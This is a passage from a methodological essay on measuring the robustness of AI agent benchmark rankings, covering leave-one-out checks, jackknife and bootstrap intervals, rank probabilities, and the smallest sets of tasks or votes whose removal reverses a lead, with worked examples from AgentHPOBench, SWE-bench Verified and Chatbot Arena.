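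Meta-analysts, who combine the results of several studies of the same question, took up the idea later. *Assessing the influence of a single study in the meta-analysis estimate* (Tobias, 1999) covered the check for users of the statistics package Stata. A follow-up program, Steichen's *METANINF*, prints a table and a graph of the combined estimate with each study omitted in turn. Viechtbauer and Cheung (2010) extended the wider set of regression diagnostics, including Cook's distance, to meta-analysis.

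Meta-analyses usually give precise studies more weight, so an odd result doesn't always have much effect on the combined result either. *Plot of Influence Diagnostics*, a page in the documentation of the R package metafor, gives an example in which three studies have unusually large residuals but only two strongly affect the combined result. It recommends finding out why those studies are unusual instead of simply removing them.

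A suite of research tasks is about the size of a small meta-analysis, such as the one in Stata's *Leave-one-out meta-analysis*, which has 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine. But those trials all estimate the effect of one vaccine on one disease, whereas the tasks in a suite may require quite different skills. Large differences are therefore less surprising between tasks than between trials, and an influential task is weaker evidence than an influential trial that something went wrong.

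### Why pass/fail leads usually survive

On pass/fail tasks no paired difference can exceed 1, so by the reversal rule, deleting one task can reverse only a lead smaller than 1/J, or 4.5 points on MLE-bench Lite. Reporting that no single deletion reversed a 6-point lead there adds no information, because no single deletion could reverse a lead that large.

When each agent has only one run per task, deleting one task can't reverse the order of two agents. Agent A's lead over agent B is a whole number of tasks, and deleting a task that A won and B lost reduces it by one, so a one-task lead becomes a tie. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71 percent on seven MLE-bench competitions with one run of each, which is six medals out of seven. A rival with five medals in one run of each would be 14.3 points behind, and deleting one competition could not put it ahead, even though a different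 result in one competition would have tied the two agents.

The check is easier to pass on a large suite, even when the agents are equally good. Suppose two agents run once on each task, each with an even chance of passing it, independently of one another. On 75 tasks, one of them will lead by two or more tasks about 81 percent of the time, and a lead of that size survives dropping any single task. On seven tasks, the figure is 42 percent.

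Partial credit doesn't remove the problem if scores have a ceiling. In *MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working in teams, the Meta-Team system beat the ReAct baseline by an average of 2.00 points over 48 tasks. It scored higher on 15 tasks, lower on 13 and the same on 20. Dropping one task could reverse the lead only if Meta-Team had won that task by more than 48 × 2.00 = 96 points, which on a 100-point scale would take a near-perfect score against a near-zero one. The lead is therefore almost certain to survive every deletion, even though its 95 percent interval of −6.14 to 10.05 gives little reason to believe that Meta-Team is better.

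A pass mark can also remove the differences the check is meant to examine. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs of eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, contest scores separated the top ten agents, but all ten tied when the pass mark was the median human's score. If a benchmark records a continuous score, an analyst should also run the check on that score, which can show a large margin on one task.

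### Masking

When scores are unbounded, a ranking can also pass the check because two tasks both favour A heavily. If the analyst deletes one, the other may be enough to keep A ahead. Statisticians call this masking, and Huang, Burt and colleagues trace the problem to 1980s work on regression outliers in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024).

Suppose that agent A beats agent B by 0.90 on each of two tasks and loses by 0.10 on each of the other five. A's average lead is 0.186. Dropping one of A's wins cuts the lead to 0.067, and dropping one of its losses raises it to 0.233, so A stays ahead whichever task is dropped. If both wins are dropped, B leads by 0.10. A dot plot of the leads after dropping each task in turn would show no sign changes, although B won five of the seven tasks.

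Screening for outliers by their distance from the mean can also miss the pair. In the earlier example, task 1 lies 2.2 standard deviations above the mean difference, so a cut-off of two standard deviations would catch it. In the masking example, the two big wins together inflate the standard deviation, so each lies only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the same cut-off misses both. A cut-off of three could never flag a task in a suite of seven, because no value among seven can lie more than 2.27 sample standard deviations from the mean.

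Two outliers in opposite directions make a result look more fragile than it is. Suppose agent A beats agent B by 1.00 on one task, loses by 1.00 on another, and wins the other five by 0.05 each. A's mean lead is 0.036. Dropping A's big win puts B ahead by 0.125, but dropping both outliers leaves A ahead by 0.05, with a win on every remaining task.

A result can survive every single deletion and still depend on a few observations. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, reanalysed seven trials of small loans to poor households, each with at least 961 observations. Removing one observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two trials, and removing 15 was enough to reverse it in all seven. Five results would therefore have passed a leave-one-out check but failed after the removal of less than 2 percent of the data. Removing one task from a suite of seven removes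 14 percent of it, so this is a much harsher test, but it can still miss a lead that depends on two tasks. If sorting the paired differences shows that two or three are far larger than the rest, the analyst needs to delete those tasks together before calling the lead robust.

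## Jackknife and bootstrap estimates of uncertainty across tasks

The jackknife estimates a standard error from the spread of the leave-one-out results, scaled up because those results share tasks. It also estimates bias, the amount by which a result tends to be too high or too low because the suite has only J tasks.

### From leave-one-out results to a standard error

Let θ be a result from all J tasks, θ_i the same result without task i, and θ_avg the average of the J leave-one-out results. In the form that *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) gives, the two estimates are

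bias = (J − 1) × (θ_avg − θ)

standard error = √[ ((J − 1) / J) × Σ_i (θ_i − θ_avg)² ]

An ordinary variance divides the sum of squares by J − 1, whereas the jackknife barely reduces it. The plain average shows why. Dropping task i moves the average by (d_i − mean) / (J − 1), so the leave-one-out results are J − 1 times less spread out than the paired differences themselves. Substituting this into the formula gives

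standard error = √[ Σ_i (d_i − mean)² / (J × (J − 1)) ] = s / √J

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. This is the textbook standard error of a mean, as Efron and Gong (1983), in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, point out, and the bias estimate is zero. In the invented seven-task example, s is 0.471 and the standard error is 0.471 / √7 = 0.178, which is larger than A's lead of 0.15.

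Maurice Quenouille devised the jackknife in 1949 to correct bias. John Tukey added the standard error in 1958 and named the method after the pocket knife, a rough tool for many jobs. He also suggested an interval based on Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in a spread estimated from a few values. With seven tasks, the 95 percent interval extends 2.45 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. A's lead of 0.15 therefore has an interval from −0.29 to +0.59, so either agent could be well ahead. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, found only slight encouragement for Tukey's t method in general. For a plain average, the method is exact if the differences are normally distributed, and rough if one of them is as extreme as A's win on task 1.

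The jackknife is more useful when a result has no textbook formula. Suppose a developer claims A scores 30 percent more than B because the ratio of their averages is 1.30. The seven leave-one-out ratios range from 0.96 to 1.54 and average 1.321, so the estimated bias is 6 × (1.321 − 1.304) = 0.10. Correcting for this bias reduces A's advantage from 30 percent to 20 percent, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. Dropping task 5 produces the highest ratio, even though the agents tie on that task.

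### When one task supplies the whole lead

If A beats B by m on one task and ties on all the others, the mean difference is m/J. The squared deviations add up to m² × (J − 1)/J, so s² = m²/J, and the standard error is

s / √J = m / J

If two agents tie on every task but one, the winner's lead in mean score is exactly one jackknife standard error, regardless of the number of tasks or the margin on that task. A margin ten times as large multiplies both the lead and its standard error by ten.

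When A has the same margin on k tasks and ties on the rest, the lead is √[k × (J − 1) / (J − k)] standard errors:

| Tasks supplying the lead | 7 tasks in all | 20 tasks in all | 75 tasks in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 1.83 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.04 |
| Needed for a 95 percent interval above zero | 2.45 | 2.09 | 1.99 |

On all three sizes of suite, A needs four such wins.

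If dropping one task reverses a lead in a plain average, that lead is smaller than one standard error. When dropping task i reverses the order, the average difference on the other tasks, u, is negative. The lead is (d_i + (J − 1) × u) / J, which is therefore less than d_i / J. By itself, the gap between task i and the other tasks makes the standard error at least (d_i − u) / J, which is more than d_i / J.

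So when the t interval for a plain average excludes zero, no single deletion can reverse the result. The converse doesn't hold. In the masking example, A has two wins of 0.90 and five losses of 0.10. A stays ahead after every deletion, but the interval runs from −0.27 to +0.64. For a plain average, the interval is the stricter test, and the deletions show which task affects the result most.

### Medians, maxima and ranks

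Some evaluators prefer the median difference because one huge margin can't move it far. In the invented example, the median is 0.00. Dropping any of the three tasks below the median raises it to 0.025, dropping any of the three above lowers it to −0.025, and dropping the middle task leaves it at zero. These values give a jackknife standard error of 0.057, which depends only on the three central differences. Efron showed that the jackknife is unreliable for the median even in large samples, where its variance estimate is the true variance multiplied by a random factor with a mean of 2 and a variance of 20.

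J − 1 of the J deletions leave a maximum, such as an agent's best score on any task, unchanged. The jackknife standard error is then (J − 1)/J times the gap between the two highest scores, regardless of the other scores. The jackknife fails in a similar way for ranks. If an agent keeps first place after every deletion, the standard error of its rank is zero, however small or large its lead. In the invented example, one deletion moves A to second, and the standard error of its rank is 0.86 places.

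The jackknife works for results that respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Shao and Wu (1989), in *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation*, proved that for others, including medians, the number of observations deleted at a time has to grow with the sample. This is the delete-d jackknife. It recomputes the result for each of the M possible sets of d deleted tasks, and

standard error = √[ ((J − d) / (d × M)) × Σ (result − average result)² ]

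*The Jackknife Estimation Method* (2016) gives a condition for medians and other quantiles: d must be between √J and J − 1. For seven tasks, d = 3 meets this condition and requires 35 recalculations. For 75 tasks, d must be at least 9. There are about 126 billion possible sets of nine tasks, so an analyst would use a random selection of them.

For a plain average, the formula again gives s/√J for any d. For the median in the invented example, deleting three tasks at a time gives 0.052, hardly different from the 0.057 for one at a time. Shao and Wu's result concerns large samples, so it offers little assurance for seven tasks.

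### The paired task bootstrap

Efron's alternative was the bootstrap, which treats the observed tasks as a stand-in for the wider population and draws new suites from them. The jackknife approximates it with a straight-line formula, which is why the two agree on averages and part company on medians. For a table with one row per task and one column per agent, the procedure is:

1. Draw J rows at random with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all.
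2. Recompute the result from the drawn rows, including any normalisation or curve fitting that depends on the set of tasks.
3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recomputed results as a 95 percent interval.
5. Count how often the conclusion held.

Drawing whole rows keeps the comparison paired, because every agent faces the same resampled suite. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) does this with sets of prompts, and warns that drawing separately for each model would destroy the pairing. Ignoring the pairing can greatly overstate the uncertainty in the difference between two scores. Longjohn and colleagues calculate that when two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and similar variances, the standard deviation of their difference is about 70 percent of what it would be if the scores were unrelated. In the invented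 example, treating A's and B's scores as unrelated would give their difference a standard error of 0.266 instead of 0.178.

With seven tasks, a given task is absent from (6/7)⁷ = 34 percent of resamples. In the invented example, A leads in every resample that includes task 1, because a win of 1.20 outweighs even six losses of 0.15. When task 1 is absent, B usually leads. A leads in 73 percent of resamples, B leads in 25 percent, and the agents tie in 2 percent. Doubling A's margin on task 1 would leave all three figures unchanged.

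The 73 percent mostly reflects how often a random draw happens to include task 1. It is not the probability that A is the better agent, which would also depend on prior beliefs about the agents. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* and *What Comes Next?* (2026) both reject interpreting their own resampling frequencies as that kind of probability.

### Intervals from very few tasks

The bootstrap interval for A's lead in the invented example runs from −0.07 to +0.51, about a third narrower than the t interval. Some of the difference arises because the bootstrap standard error of an average is s/√J multiplied by √((J − 1)/J), as Efron and Gong show, which gives 0.165 here instead of 0.178. The percentile method also doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only seven values. With normally distributed differences, these two effects together would make the interval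 about 26 percent too narrow on seven tasks, 13 percent on 14 tasks and 2 percent on 75.

An interval that is too narrow is a bigger problem for some claims than for others. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, resamples its 14 held-out tasks 5,000 times and reports 90 percent intervals. It mostly uses them to show that two results can't be told apart, and a wider interval would only strengthen that conclusion. A developer who claims a lead because a bootstrap interval on seven tasks just excludes zero has weaker support, since a slightly wider interval could include zero.

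The bootstrap can badly understate uncertainty when one agent wins every task. If A beats B on all seven tasks, A leads in every resample, even if every margin is tiny. Yet if the two agents were equally good, one of them would still win all seven tasks in one suite out of 64.

Drawing more resamples doesn't help much, since seven tasks allow only 1,716 different ones, ignoring order. When Efron and Gong estimated the standard error of a correlation, using 512 resamples instead of 128 improved the estimate only slightly, and they judged any further increase pointless. Rank frequencies and the ends of intervals usually need several thousand resamples, but the extra ones only remove the random error of the simulation.

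The error bar is also uncertain. In another experiment, Efron and Gong estimated the standard error of a trimmed mean, an average without the most extreme values, from samples of 15. The bootstrap and jackknife estimates were both right on average, but they typically varied from sample to sample by 25 and 30 percent respectively for normally distributed data, and by 32 and 38 percent for skewed data. For the plain average of seven normally distributed differences, s/√J varies by about 29 percent. The t interval is the safer choice for a claim about an average over so few tasks, and it is best read alongside the seven differences.

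### Resampling runs as well as tasks

When each agent has several runs per task, a two-level bootstrap that draws tasks and then draws K runs for each agent within each drawn task usually counts run-to-run variance more than once. An agent's observed average on a task already includes noise from its runs, so the variance between task averages is V_task + V_run/K, in Wang's notation for the task and run components. Dividing this by the number of tasks, J, gives the full variance of the score. Redrawing the runs adds a further V_run × (K − 1) / (J × K²).

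Suppose the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 between tasks and 0.3 between runs, with three runs per task. On seven tasks, the true standard error is 0.100. Resampling only the tasks gives about 0.093, and resampling both tasks and runs gives about 0.107, both close to the true value. On 75 tasks, resampling only the tasks is almost exact, but resampling both overstates the error by 13 percent.

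Drawing whole tasks with all their runs attached is therefore a good default. Redrawing runs instead estimates how the result would vary if the same agents attempted the same tasks again. To do this, the analyst keeps the tasks fixed and draws runs within each one, separately for each agent, because run 2 of one agent has no connection with run 2 of another. With three runs per task, this method understates the run-to-run standard error by 18 percent. For an average, multiplying the standard error by √(K / (K − 1)), where K is the number of runs per task, corrects this.

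Longjohn and colleagues apply the same idea to image benchmarks, resampling the test images within each task but keeping the tasks fixed. Their intervals therefore leave out any uncertainty from the choice of tasks. As an alternative, they offer a Bayesian hierarchical model that describes all of a model's task scores with one shared distribution, which stabilizes the estimates for tasks with little data. But the choice of that distribution can decide the result. In their example of two models that differ on one small task, the bootstrap interval for the gap includes zero, while the hierarchical interval excludes it after they give each model prior information equivalent to about 4,000 extra answers per task.

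### Resampling task families

Related tasks can make a result look more precise than it is. Imagine that the builders of the invented benchmark add a near-copy of each task, and that both agents get the same scores on the copies. A's lead is still 0.15, but s/√J falls from 0.178 to 0.121 because J is now 14. Treating each pair as a family brings the error back to 0.178. For G families,

standard error = (1/J) × √[ (G / (G − 1)) × Σ_g (sum of d_i − mean over family g)² ]

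If every family has one task, this is s/√J again. The bootstrap equivalent draws families with replacement and includes every task in each one. METR's 83-task suite would then have 37 units to draw from. Family errors can also be smaller than task-level errors if A tends to win one task in a family and lose another, because the two results cancel within the family.

Another option is to resample tasks within each family or category, keeping the number from each fixed, as *AgentHPOBench* (2026) does. This fits a claim about suites with the same mix of categories. It can't work for a family with one task, because every resample would contain that task exactly once, and it would add nothing to the estimated error however influential it was.

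### Rank probabilities and the m-out-of-N bootstrap

The full ranking is usually less stable than the top position. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, each of the four models in the middle of the table kept its exact place in only 27 to 48 percent of resamples, though this is a strict test, since moving one place counts as a failure. *What Comes Next?*, a benchmark of multimedia storytelling, reports that its top system beat the runner-up in 89.11 percent of resamples but came first among all 32 systems in 88.14 percent, because a third system sometimes overtook both. The gap between these two percentages would be larger if the systems' scores were closer together.

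Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that the ordinary bootstrap can give wrong rank probabilities when the ranked items are truly tied, however large the sample is. If two agents, A and B, are equally good, each should rank first half the time. But the bootstrap centers its resamples on the observed lead rather than zero, so if luck puts A one standard error ahead, A leads in about 84 percent of resamples. With many tasks, A's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so in about one benchmark out of ten, one of the two agents leads in at least 95 percent of resamples.

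The m-out-of-N bootstrap reduces this problem by drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. Smaller resamples are noisier, so a lead due to luck counts for less. If A leads by one standard error on a 500-task benchmark, resamples of 268 tasks lower the share in which A leads from 84 to about 77 percent, and resamples of 41 tasks lower it to about 61 percent. Hall and Miller show that the method recovers the right probabilities for exact ties if m grows with N while m/N shrinks toward zero. It can still fail when the true gap is about as small as the sampling error, which is likely to be common at the top of a leaderboard.

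Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, apply this bootstrap to 14 sets of benchmark results. They set m to N^0.9, rounded down, draw 5,000 resamples and rank all the agents in each. Their report, which they call RULER, has four parts:

- The rank probability is the share of resamples in which an agent takes a given place, with tied agents splitting the places between them.
- The rank interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of an agent's ranks, so it covers at least 80 percent of resamples.
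- A tier is a group of agents, taken in leaderboard order, whose rank intervals all include at least one common rank.
- The score adjustment estimates how much luck has raised the score at each place, since the top place tends to go to an agent that was lucky as well as good.

For place k, the adjustment is

√(m/N) × average of (score in the resample − score on all N tasks)

where both scores belong to the agent that takes place k in that resample. The square root scales the noise of m tasks back to that of N.

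Xu and colleagues' main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues from 12 code repositories, with 173 entries in a February 2026 snapshot. They call the entries models, though an entry includes its scaffold if it has one. Two entries built on Claude 4.5 Opus tied for the lead at 79.2 percent. Their rank-1 probabilities were only 30.5 and 29.0 percent, compared with 26.4 percent for the third entry, which scored 78.8 percent. Both leaders' rank intervals ran from 1 to 6, and 13 entries shared the top tier.

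The size of that tier depends on how wide the intervals are, which is a matter of convention. It has 13 models when the intervals cover 80 percent of resamples, 24 at 95 percent, and 29 at 99 percent. Agents share a tier when their results on these tasks aren't enough to rank them, so they aren't necessarily equal.

The adjustment lowers the two leaders' scores by 0.90 percentage points, to 78.3 percent. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points. Adjustments were largest on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, at 3.07 and 3.86 points. To test the method, Xu and colleagues chose the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before adjustment and 0.73 after.

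They also simulated 500-task benchmarks with two models. When the models' true success rates were half a percentage point apart, the worse model won 43.4 percent of the time. When the gap was 10 points, resamples of 268 tasks gave the better model a 96.9 percent probability of ranking first, but resamples of 41 tasks gave it only 80.8 percent. Small resamples can therefore make a real lead look less certain, and no general rule gives the best resample size, m.

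This evidence doesn't cover suites as small as RE-Bench. The smallest benchmarks in the study have 50 tasks, and the theory assumes many tasks with scores between 0 and 1, whereas RE-Bench scores have no upper limit. With seven tasks, m would be 5. In the invented example, using that value raises the share of resamples in which B leads from 25 to 32 percent, but there is no good reason to trust the 32 percent figure more.

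Xu and colleagues also allowed for correlation between issues from the same repository by applying one random multiplier to all of a repository's results. The adjustment for first place barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.16 points (the 0.90 above is an average over the two tied places). However, the top tier fell from 13 models to four, and the third entry had the highest probability of ranking first, at 33.8 percent.

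The drop from 13 to four doesn't show that the ranking is more certain than it first seemed. Twelve repositories are few units to estimate from, and Xu and colleagues call the exercise a stress test. Some of the drop probably comes from a difference in noise between the two versions. The ordinary version ranks models on 268 tasks at a time, which makes scores about 1.37 times as noisy as they are on all 500, while the repository version keeps the noise at the 500-task level. On another benchmark, of customer-service agents in telecoms, grouping tasks into three issue types had the opposite effect, lowering the leader's rank-1 probability from 94.3 to 75.5 percent.

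### If the tasks are not a random sample

All these intervals treat the tasks as random draws from a larger population. Benchmark builders instead pick tasks with available data, a clear metric and a manageable running time, and often aim for variety. A critic can fairly say that the seven tasks in RE-Bench weren't drawn from any population of research tasks, so a standard error across them has no clear meaning. Xu and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They describe the population behind each of their benchmarks as a modelling target and say that the released tasks need not be a random sample from it.

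The interval can be read as an estimate of how much the result would vary if the same builders made another suite in the same way. Its accuracy depends on how they chose the tasks. If they deliberately balanced the suite across several areas, and would do so again, the interval is probably too wide, because simple resampling also varies the balance. If they took several tasks from one source, it is probably too narrow. The AIRS-Bench team chose its 20 tasks to match its agents' averages on a pool of about 100, so s/√20 would overstate the likely error relative to that pool, at least for those agents.

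A more modest interpretation of the bootstrap doesn't assume that the tasks were sampled from a population. Each resample reweights the existing tasks, so that some count more than once and some not at all. The interval then shows how far the result moves when the weights change at random. This describes only the table of scores, so it holds however the builders chose the tasks. If B leads in a quarter of these reweightings, A's lead depends heavily on how much each task counts.

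Under either reading, the interval doesn't cover the kinds of task that the builders systematically left out. If a suite contains only problems that an agent can finish in a day on one GPU, resampling it can't show how the agents would compare on a six-month project. Run-to-run error is enough for a claim about these tasks alone, but the claim should name the suite and go no further than, for example, "agent A scored higher than agent B on these seven tasks."

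## Dropping several tasks or whole groups of tasks

An agent's lead may survive the removal of any one task but still depend on two or three tasks together. The smallest reversing set measures this dependence by finding the fewest tasks whose removal reverses a stated conclusion.

### Finding the set for an average

Agent A leads agent B on average when the paired differences d_1 to d_J add up to more than zero. Removing a set of tasks subtracts their differences from that total, so B moves ahead exactly when

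sum of d_i over the removed tasks > sum of d_i over all tasks

Removing the k tasks with the largest differences in the leader's favor reduces its lead the most, so if that doesn't reverse the order, removing any other k tasks won't either. To find the smallest set that reverses the order, an analyst sorts the differences from largest to smallest and adds them up until the running total exceeds the total for the whole suite. In the earlier masking example, A's two wins of 0.90 and five losses of 0.10 total 1.30. One win is 0.90, which is less than 1.30, and two are 1.80, which is more, so the smallest reversing set has two tasks.

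The same method works for related claims. To test whether A ranks first, the analyst repeats the search against each rival and takes the smallest answer. For a full ranking, the analyst only needs to check neighbours, because any change of order must reverse at least one neighbouring pair. To test whether A scores at least 30 percent more than B, the analyst takes A's score minus 1.3 times B's on each task and sums the results. To drop whole families, the analyst adds up the differences within each family and sorts the family totals.

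Sometimes no reversing set exists. If A never loses a task, removing all of its wins produces only a tie. Because task scores are bounded, a reversing set also has a minimum size. On pass/fail tasks with one run each, it must contain more tasks than A's lead. Dong and colleagues report that the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified span 3.6 percentage points, or 18 of its 500 tasks. Moving the tenth agent ahead of the first would therefore require deleting at least 19 tasks, yet their analysis places all ten in one statistical tier. On a large benchmark, a reversing set of 19 tasks can seem reassuringly large even when the agents are too close to separate.

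As a rough guide, if the paired differences follow a normal distribution, a lead that only just reaches 95 percent significance typically reverses after about 5 deletions from 7 tasks, 7 from 30, or 10 from 75.

### AgentHPOBench: four tasks out of 30

*AgentHPOBench* tests whether agents can choose good training settings for 30 machine learning experiments, each from a different public code repository. The agent sees a baseline run, then proposes five configurations one at a time, with access to each one's results before proposing the next. Only the fifth configuration is scored. A score of 0 matches the baseline, and 1 matches a published or documented reference result. Scores are capped between −1 and 1.

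Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with an average of 0.407, and GPT-5.5 came second with 0.305. The cap means that no paired difference can exceed 2, while Claude's total lead over the 30 tasks is 3.05. No single task can therefore reverse the order, whatever the results. The published scores for each task show how many tasks it takes:

| Task removed, in order | Claude minus GPT-5.5 | Claude's lead on the remaining tasks |
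|---|---|---|
| None | | +0.102 |
| RankUp (regression on face images) | +1.027 | +0.070 |
| TabMini (classifying DNA sequences) | +1.000 | +0.037 |
| NoisyGL (classifying papers in a citation network) | +0.755 | +0.010 |
| SparseTSF (time series forecasting) | +0.491 | −0.008 |

Removing the four tasks in the table reverses the ranking of Claude and GPT-5.5, and no smaller set does. Claude scored higher on 13 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored higher on nine, and they tied on eight. The two were within 0.07 of each other on 20 of the 30 tasks, and removing those 20 would triple Claude's lead to 0.30.

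The large margins partly reflect how the benchmark scales its scores. On TabMini, the baseline is 0.928 and the reference is 0.930. GPT-5.5 ended at the baseline and scored 0, while Claude reached 0.970 and scored the maximum of 1. Without the cap, Claude's score on this task would be about 20, which alone would account for most of its lead. According to the paper, scores remain sensitive to a small gap between baseline and reference even with the cap.

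The size of Claude's lead on RankUp depends on which attempt counts. GPT-5.5's error was 17.8 on its fourth attempt and 47.0 on its fifth, while Claude's was 16.5 on its fifth. Counting GPT-5.5's fourth attempt instead would cut the difference on that task from 1.03 to 0.04. But scoring every task by each agent's best attempt raises Claude's overall lead to 0.122, so the rule of counting the final attempt doesn't explain the overall lead.

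### Dropping the two graph tasks

NoisyGL and another task, tunedGNN, both involve training a graph neural network on Cora, a dataset of citations between papers. They are the only tasks in the benchmark's graph category, so it is natural to drop them together. Claude was 0.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.5 on each, and these two gaps account for 39 percent of its total lead. Dropping both tasks reduces the lead from 0.102 to 0.067.

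The same deletion rearranges the agents below the top two:

| Agent | All 30 tasks | Without the graph tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.112 | 0.192 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 0.110 | 0.189 |

Without the two graph tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro drops from third place to a near tie for fifth with Qwen3-32B, behind GLM-4.7 and Kimi-2.6. GLM-4.7 and Kimi-2.6 scored −1 on both graph tasks, which outweighed their advantage over DeepSeek on the other 28 tasks.

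DeepSeek also loses third place when a single task is dropped. On the iTransformer forecasting task, its error was 0.180, compared with 0.185 for Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-14B. The baseline and reference are only 0.003 apart, so this small difference became a score of 1.00 for DeepSeek and −0.45 for the other two. Without that task, both models pass DeepSeek, which again falls to fifth.

Claude still leads GPT-5.5 after removing any one of the benchmark's seven categories, by margins ranging from 0.067 without the graph tasks to 0.126 without the reinforcement learning tasks. Reversing the lead requires removing three categories (graph learning, computer vision and structured learning), which together contain 13 tasks. GPT-5.5 is then ahead by about 0.001.

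The paper also reports a bootstrap with 20,000 resamples, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.007 to 0.208 for Claude's lead. Resampling keeps the mix of categories fixed, so every resample includes two graph tasks, though the same task may be drawn twice. Claude beat GPT-5.5 on both graph tasks, so the category adds at least 0.029 to its lead in every resample, and the bootstrap doesn't test what happens to the lead without that category.

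Treating the 30 tasks as one pool instead gives a standard error of 0.061 and a t interval from −0.02 to 0.23, which includes zero. The evidence for Claude's lead is therefore weaker for suites with a different mix of categories. Neither interval separates variation between runs from variation between tasks, because the benchmark has only one run of each agent.

### Searching when a ranking comes from a fitted model

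Sorting works because the differences are additive. In a fitted model, the effect of removing one task can depend on which others remain, so an exact search has to refit the model for every possible set of tasks.

| Tasks in the suite | Sets of 1 | Sets of 2 | Sets of 3 | Sets of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 21 | 35 | 35 |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 27,405 |
| 75 | 75 | 2,775 | 67,525 | 1,215,450 |

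If each fit takes a second, testing every pair among 75 tasks takes 46 minutes, and testing every set of four takes two weeks. Datasets with thousands of observations are far worse. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that testing every set of four among just 400 observations would take more than 33 years at that speed. They propose an approximation:

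1. Give every observation a weight of 1, so that changing a weight to 0 deletes the observation.
2. Fit the model once, and calculate how quickly the result changes as each weight moves slightly away from 1. Call this rate ψ_n for observation n.
3. Assume that the rate stays constant all the way down to a weight of 0. Deleting a set of observations then changes the result by minus the sum of their rates.
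4. Sort the observations by ψ_n and add up the largest until the predicted result reverses.
5. Delete those observations and refit the model.

The method needs only two full fits and one quick calculation per observation. If the refit in step 5 reverses the result, that proves removing this set is enough. If it doesn't, removing a different set of the same size might still reverse the result.

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to well-known economics studies. In a trial of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1 percent of the data reversed the sign of some estimated health effects. Other results survived the removal of 5 or even 10 percent. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, trimming outliers didn't necessarily make the results less sensitive.

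The approximation suits large datasets because deleting a few observations barely changes the total weight. For a plain average, ψ_i is (d_i − mean) / J, so the predicted effect of deleting k tasks divides their summed deviations by J, whereas the exact effect divides them by J − k. The prediction therefore understates the exact effect by a fraction k/J, which is negligible for two observations out of 50,000 but 14 percent for one task out of seven.

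That error can change the answer. In the invented seven-task example, A's whole lead comes from its win of 1.20 on task 1. The approximation predicts an exact tie without that task, but B actually leads by 0.025. On AgentHPOBench, it predicts that Claude still leads by 0.006 after the four deletions in the table, so reversing the ranking appears to take five deletions when four are enough. With seven tasks, there are only 126 ways to drop one or more and keep at least one, so an analyst can try them all.

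### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied this approximation to chatbot leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a rating θ for each chatbot, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

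To test whether the set of top-k models can change, they check each model inside the set against each one outside it, starting with the closest pairs. After every approximate search, they remove the votes it selected and refit the ratings exactly.

Removing two votes out of 57,477 changed the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. More surprising results affect these ratings more, so a loss to a weak model lowers a strong model's rating more than a loss to a close rival.

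The other leaderboards varied widely in how many votes it took to change the top model:

| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
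| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. That is plausible, but the size of the lead also matters, because more votes would have to be dropped to unseat a clear winner on any leaderboard.

These counts are upper limits, since the search can miss smaller sets. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used a related search on the same number of Chatbot Arena votes and needed five deletions, compared with two for Huang and colleagues. On Webdev Arena, they needed 179, compared with 18 for Huang and colleagues. The two studies handle ties differently, which may explain part of this gap.

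The percentages don't apply to research benchmarks. A vote is one person's judgement of one pair of answers, while a task in a research benchmark may represent several day-long runs. Even in a 75-task suite, one task is more than 1 percent of the data, so dropping whole tasks can't reproduce a test that removes a smaller share.

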